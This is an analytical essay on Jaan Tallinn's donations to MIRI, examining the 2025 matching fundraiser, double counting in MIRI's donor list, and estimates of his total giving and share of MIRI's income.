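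Money came in slowly at first. Mueller (2025) noted on LessWrong, in *Alexander Mueller's Shortform*, that MIRI's fundraiser had reached only $547,024, but thought donations would probably speed up towards the end of the year. A donor who had just given about $1,000 replied that half of the total was matching money. The donor added that, at that pace, donors would have given only about $368,000 by the deadline, and MIRI would lose at least $1.2 million of the match.

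Donations did speed up. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a final figure of $1,802,437 from about 350 donors. They gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from that day on, including $582,427 on 31 December. MIRI earned the full match, which brought the total to $3,409,437. This was 57 percent of the goal, but more than any previous MIRI fundraiser had raised. New donors outnumbered returning ones by 195 to 155 but gave only 38 percent of the money, so the drive partly achieved the wider base of support that Tallinn wanted.

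### Whether the match caused the late rush

Donors gave about $21,000 a day up to Christmas Eve, about $118,000 a day over the next six days, and almost five times that on the last day. MIRI attributes the increase to many donors rallying to close the gap and secure the match. But 31 December is also the last day Americans can make a gift that counts against that year's taxes, and year-end donors often wait until the end.

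Because MIRI chose a deadline at the end of December, it is nearly impossible to separate the match's effect on donations from that of taxes and habit. SFF also offered deadlines at the end of March, June and September. If MIRI had picked March, a rush of donations that month would have been evidence of the match's effect, separate from any December rush due to taxes and habit.

The best evidence that the match affected giving is that MIRI's first count, in January, came to just over $1.6 million, almost exactly the size of the pledge. The total reached $1.8 million only after MIRI added late cheques, employers' gifts and other payments that arrived in the new year. Donors following the total in the last hours would have seen it approach the match's limit, and some probably gave to help reach it. The total could also have landed near the limit by chance, so this evidence is suggestive rather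 than strong.

The end of the year probably explains most of the timing, and the match probably explains some of the amount. If the match had the same 19 percent effect as in Karlan and List's mailing experiment, it brought in about $288,000 of the $1.8 million. The true figure could be well above that, because MIRI would have lost a large and visible sum if these donors had not given.

### What would have happened to the unearned money

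Gifts to this drive probably did bring MIRI more of Tallinn's money, which is doubtful for the earlier drives. In the formula for a counterfactual match, *a* is the chance that a gift brings in extra matching money, and it was high here. Even by the final count, donors were about $387,000 short of the full match when 31 December began. SFF's rules exclude payments that arrived after the deadline, so the real margin at the end may have been only a few thousand dollars. Some donors would have given more if others had given less, so *a* was below 1.

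The other factor, *b*, depends on whether MIRI would have received the money anyway. A commenter in Mueller's thread who worked part-time for SFF explained that any money MIRI failed to match would go back to Tallinn. It would not go to another applicant, because SFF had no fixed budget and funders decide how much to give as a round goes on. Tallinn could still have given the money to MIRI later, but the commenter expected a failed fundraiser to make SFF less enthusiastic about MIRI in future. So *b* was probably also high, and a donor who gave $1,000 that December could reasonably expect MIRI to gain close to $2,000.

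The result is different if the comparison starts earlier, when MIRI applied. The same commenter guessed that without a request for matching, SFF would have given MIRI "less, but not a lot less". If that means 90 percent as much, MIRI would have received about $1.45 million with no conditions, and the pledge gained it about $160,000 plus any extra donations the match inspired. If donors had given only the $368,000 projected in the LessWrong thread, MIRI would have received over $1 million less from Tallinn than it would have through an ordinary grant.

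Most of the money that donors "unlocked" was therefore at risk only because MIRI had agreed to risk it. This resembles Srinivasan's 2011 party plan, which made his match real by inventing a way to lose the money. MIRI had a better reason, since the arrangement pushed it to find new donors and let them influence how much of Tallinn's money it received. The donors' gifts also helped charity as a whole less than they helped MIRI, because Tallinn might have given any returned money to other groups.

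In January 2026, an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. The offer might have made up for a failed fundraising drive, though it came too late to qualify for the match.

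## How to add up the total without counting money twice

Tallinn has probably given about $4.2 million for MIRI's own work and roughly $1.5 million more for projects that MIRI housed. Neither he nor MIRI has published a total. The first figure is based on an old number for his early gifts and on the assumption that all of BERI's grants to MIRI came from his money.

Adding up the entries for Tallinn, SFF and BERI in MIRI's public list of top contributors does not give the amount Tallinn donated. In the version of 30 April 2026, MIRI credits Tallinn with $1,631,447, SFF with $3,372,000 and BERI with $1,101,000, for a total of $6,104,447. The version online in November 2026 has the same figures.

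### Why the three lines don't give his total

SFF and BERI both handled other people's money. Jed McCaleb, the Future of Life Institute and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have funded MIRI or projects it housed through SFF.

MIRI also warns that its totals include "matching funds leveraged". If someone gave $1,000 in a drive that Tallinn matched, MIRI may credit that donor with $2,000. If Tallinn's total also includes the $1,000 he gave as a match, the list counts that $1,000 twice. MIRI does not explain how it treats the donor who supplied the match.

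Combining MIRI's list with other sources creates a similar problem. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists nearly $900,000 from SFF to MIRI by July 2022. That is almost certainly the $883,000 that MIRI received through SFF in 2020, of which $823,000 came from Tallinn. But MIRI's list seems to include that $823,000 in Tallinn's line, so adding the entry's figure to that line would count the money twice.

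### AI Impacts money in Tallinn's line

The list also appears to include money for housed projects. MIRI has not confirmed this, but changes in the list are strong evidence for it.

MIRI last updated the previous version on 13 November 2021 and still had it online in July 2024. Tallinn's line in that version was $1,085,447, so it rose by exactly $546,000 before April 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a grant of the same amount from Tallinn to MIRI in the second half of 2022, for the general support of AI Impacts. Between the two versions, the Future of Life Institute's line rose by $162,000, the amount the institute gave AI Impacts in 2023.

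McCaleb's line fits the same pattern. It rose by $142,000 between the middle of 2018 and November 2021, which equals the sum of the three grants SFF lists for him: $40,000 for MIRI, and $20,000 and $82,000 for AI Impacts. Three exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

MIRI has a reasonable case for counting this money, since it is the charity that legally receives it. AI Impacts names SFF among its supporters and says its new work is done at MIRI. But a donor who pays for AI Impacts' forecasting research may not have decided that MIRI's own work deserves support.

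Tallinn's five SFF grants from 2020 to 2022 add up to $1,630,000, only $1,447 less than the amount MIRI credits to him on its list. $807,000 of the grant money was for AI Impacts, so about half of the amount credited to him was for something other than MIRI's own work.

### The early gifts that seem to be missing

If those five grants make up the line, only $1,447 of it came from other donations, so the line can't be a complete record. MIRI reported $100,000 from Tallinn for the year to February 2014 alone, and he also paid part of the matching pools in the other fundraisers he backed between 2010 and 2014.

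An older figure suggests how much is missing. *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (riceissa, 2018) includes a table of donors and charities compiled for an exercise in sorting donors into groups. The table lists $604,500 from Tallinn to MIRI as of July 2018, and lists $200,000 from BERI separately.

The table cites no source for this number, but much of its MIRI data probably came from an earlier version of MIRI's own list. For example, its entries for Guy Srinivasan ($58,310) and Christian Calderon ($367,574) match the 2021 version to the dollar. If the $604,500 also came from MIRI's list, the warning about matching funds applies to it too.

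The table also appears to have at least one error. It shows the Future of Life Institute's contribution as $252, while MIRI's 2021 list shows $250,252, so it looks as if someone dropped the first three digits. Tallinn's entry could also be wrong, though it has no obvious mistake.

Tallinn's early gifts, which came to $604,500, probably dropped out of his line between 2018 and 2021. The four grants SFF had listed for him by 2021 add up to within $1,447 of that year's figure. MIRI could instead have kept the $604,500 in his line and credited some of his later grants elsewhere, but this is less likely. It would leave $480,947 of the 2021 figure to explain, and no combination of the four grants comes within $19,000 of that amount. McCaleb's early gifts stayed in his line, so this was not a general change in how MIRI made the list.

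If the $604,500 is correct and contains only Tallinn's own money, it also puts rough limits on his direct gifts before mid-2018. He paid at most $575,000 in the four matching drives, so he gave at least about $30,000 directly. If he and his partners split each pool equally, he paid about $217,000 in matching money and gave about $388,000 directly. His partners certainly paid something, so his direct gifts were probably well above the minimum.

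Tax filings are unlikely to settle the question. American charities report their large donors to the IRS, but most are allowed to remove the names from the public copy.

### BERI's line

Known grants account for all but $1,000 of BERI's $1,101,000, so a large one is unlikely to be missing from the public record. BERI had given MIRI $800,000 by the spring of 2019, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a further grant of $300,000 in March 2020. That grant was half of what MIRI had expected when it estimated its reserves for the 2019 fundraiser.

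Most or all of this was probably Tallinn's money. The last $300,000 is the least certain, because BERI granted it after SFF had started.

Counting money only when it reaches MIRI avoids double counting. If the total also included Tallinn's gifts to BERI, it would double-count the part that reached MIRI and credit MIRI with money that went elsewhere.

### SFF's line does not reconcile

The 2021 version of the list had no line for SFF. MIRI seems to have credited Tallinn's SFF grants to him personally through the $546,000 grant in 2022, and later ones to SFF. His line did not rise by the $179,000 he gave AI Impacts in 2023, although the Future of Life Institute's line did rise by its share of the same award.

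If that is right, the SFF line should consist of these awards:

| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| SFF's own fund, for MIRI and AI Impacts, 2019–20 | $90,000 |
| Tallinn, for AI Impacts, 2023 | $179,000 |
| Tallinn, for MIRI, 2024 | $54,000 |
| Tallinn, for the Eisenstat project, 2024 | $103,000 |
| Tallinn, matching pledge for MIRI, 2025 | $1,607,000 |
| Tallinn, for the Eisenstat project, 2025 | $593,000 |
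| Total | $2,626,000 |

This total is $746,000 less than the $3,372,000 on MIRI's list. The real gap is more than $1 million, because half of the 2025 Eisenstat grant went to another charity, Ashgro. Adding Tallinn's and Moskovitz's 2026 grants to AI Impacts and the Eisenstat project, which come to $851,000, still leaves the total about $190,000 short.

MIRI may have counted the 2025 match twice, once as SFF's payment and once as the donations it drew in. Twice $1,607,000, plus the two awards from 2024, is $3,371,000, only $1,000 short. But this leaves out the 2023 grant to AI Impacts and the whole 2025 Eisenstat grant, and with so many awards to combine, a sum could easily come this close by chance. The line can't be reconciled with SFF's published grants, so it is a poor basis for a total.

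The SFF line suggests that MIRI had booked the match by the end of April 2026, because the other awards in the table total only $1,019,000, less than a third of that line.

### A total built from individual grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) grant list is a better starting point because it separates MIRI from the projects MIRI housed. Tallinn's awards to MIRI itself come to $2,484,000, almost two thirds of which is the 2025 match. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* says that some recommendations may never become grants, but MIRI met the terms of the 2025 match in full.

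His awards to the housed projects are as follows:

| Round | AI Impacts | Eisenstat Research Program |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | $40,000 | – |
| First half of 2021 | $221,000 | – |
| Second half of 2022 | $546,000 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $179,000 | – |
| 2024 | – | $103,000, shared with Ashgro |
| 2025 | – | $593,000, half to Ashgro |
| 2026 | $112,000 | $65,000 |
| Total | $1,098,000 | $761,000 |

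MIRI's share of the Eisenstat money was at least $361,500, made up of half the 2025 grant and all of the 2026 grant. SFF does not say how MIRI and Ashgro divided the $103,000 from 2024, so the share could be as high as $464,500.

From 2021 to 2024, Tallinn gave AI Impacts $946,000 through MIRI and gave MIRI itself only $54,000. Reporting a single total of about $1 million received by MIRI would wrongly suggest that he had steadily supported MIRI's own work through those years.

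Adding the earlier money gives this estimate of what Tallinn provided up to November 2026:

| Money | Amount | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| SFF awards to MIRI itself | $2,484,000 | Named in SFF's list |
| Gifts up to July 2018 | $604,500 | One table with no stated source |
| BERI's grants | $1,100,000 | Amounts known; probably all his money |
| *MIRI's own work* | *$4,188,500* | |
| AI Impacts | $1,098,000 | Named in SFF's list |
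| Eisenstat Research Program | $361,500 to $464,500 | Split of one grant unknown |
| *Everything paid to MIRI* | *$5.65 to $5.75 million* | |

Counting only money that SFF or MIRI has recorded under Tallinn's name gives about $2.6 million for MIRI's own work, which is the SFF awards plus the $100,000 from 2013–14. This total is certainly too low, because it excludes the first matching drive and everything that went through BERI.

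The larger total is within about 8 percent of the $6.1 million from MIRI's list, but mostly by luck. The list appears to omit Tallinn's early gifts, while the unexplained part of SFF's line more than makes up for them.

### Tallinn beside MIRI's other donors

On MIRI's list, Tallinn's total is only $4,447 more than the Thiel Foundation's $1,627,000. The totals are this close because of how MIRI recorded Tallinn's money. By the estimate above, he has given MIRI's own work about two and a half times as much as the foundation has. But Thiel's support mostly came earlier, when the organisation was much smaller. By mid-2018, Tallinn's recorded gifts were only 37 percent of the Thiel Foundation's total, or about half if BERI's first two grants are included.

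Several donors have given far more than either of them. Open Philanthropy is listed as giving $15,925,143. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given $5,411,216, most of it in a single gift in May 2021 that Timelines values at $4,378,159. At about the same time, an anonymous donor gave $15,592,829 in another cryptocurrency, on the condition that MIRI spend no more than $2.5 million of it a year until 2024.

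That anonymous donor is not in the list of top contributors, which includes only people who want recognition. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page includes anonymous donors. Its list of those who have given at least $500,000 begins with an Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021, and Tallinn is fifth. The donors seem to be listed by total given, and SFF is absent, so his rank probably depends on the same incomplete line.

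In early 2026, MIRI announced $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from another anonymous donor. Moskovitz's gift was larger than everything Tallinn is known to have given MIRI and the projects it has housed since 2009. Moskovitz is also the main funder of Open Philanthropy, through his foundation Good Ventures, so his total support for MIRI is larger still.

### His share of MIRI's income

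Tallinn's share of MIRI's funding has varied greatly from year to year. It was about 6 percent of the income that MIRI listed by donor for 2013–14.

Tallinn's share was considerably higher in 2020. Open Philanthropy gave $7,703,750 for two years, or about $3.85 million a year. BERI gave $300,000, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000, and McCaleb and SFF's own fund together gave $60,000. Tallinn's $823,000 was 16 percent of the year's total from these donors, including him, or 22 percent if BERI's grant is counted as his. His share of all income must have been lower, since these figures leave out MIRI's smaller donors.

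The next year, SFF listed nothing from him for MIRI's own work, while Buterin and the anonymous donor gave almost $20 million.

Tallinn's 2025 match supplied 47 percent of the money raised in MIRI's December fundraiser, but 10 percent of the $16.3 million in new money that includes the two bigger gifts that followed. MIRI could announce the match before the fundraiser and use it to attract other donors, which it couldn't do with the later $12.9 million because it didn't know that money was coming.

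These percentages are approximations based on announced gifts. Calculating exact shares would require denominators from MIRI's annual accounts, which outside accountants reviewed for 2012 to 2015 and audited for 2016 to 2024.

### MIRI's share of Tallinn's giving

MIRI has become a small part of Tallinn's philanthropy. In 2020 he pledged to give away at least the value of 20,000 ether (Ethereum's currency) each year for five years, calculated at that year's lowest price. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports $22 million in "endpoint grants" in 2021, against a commitment of $14.4 million. His $221,000 for AI Impacts was 1 percent of the $22 million, and SFF lists nothing from him for MIRI itself that year.

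For 2024, Tallinn's commitment was $42 million, and he reported $51 million in grants. MIRI received $54,000 in that year's SFF round, about a tenth of 1 percent of the $51 million. His largest grant in the round was $1,621,000 to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, 30 times what MIRI received. The Eisenstat project, which MIRI partly housed, received nearly twice as much as MIRI.

The $1,607,000 match a year later was about 30 times MIRI's 2024 grant. It makes up more than a third of the estimated $4.2 million for MIRI's own work. Until the end of 2025, that total was about $2.6 million over some sixteen years.
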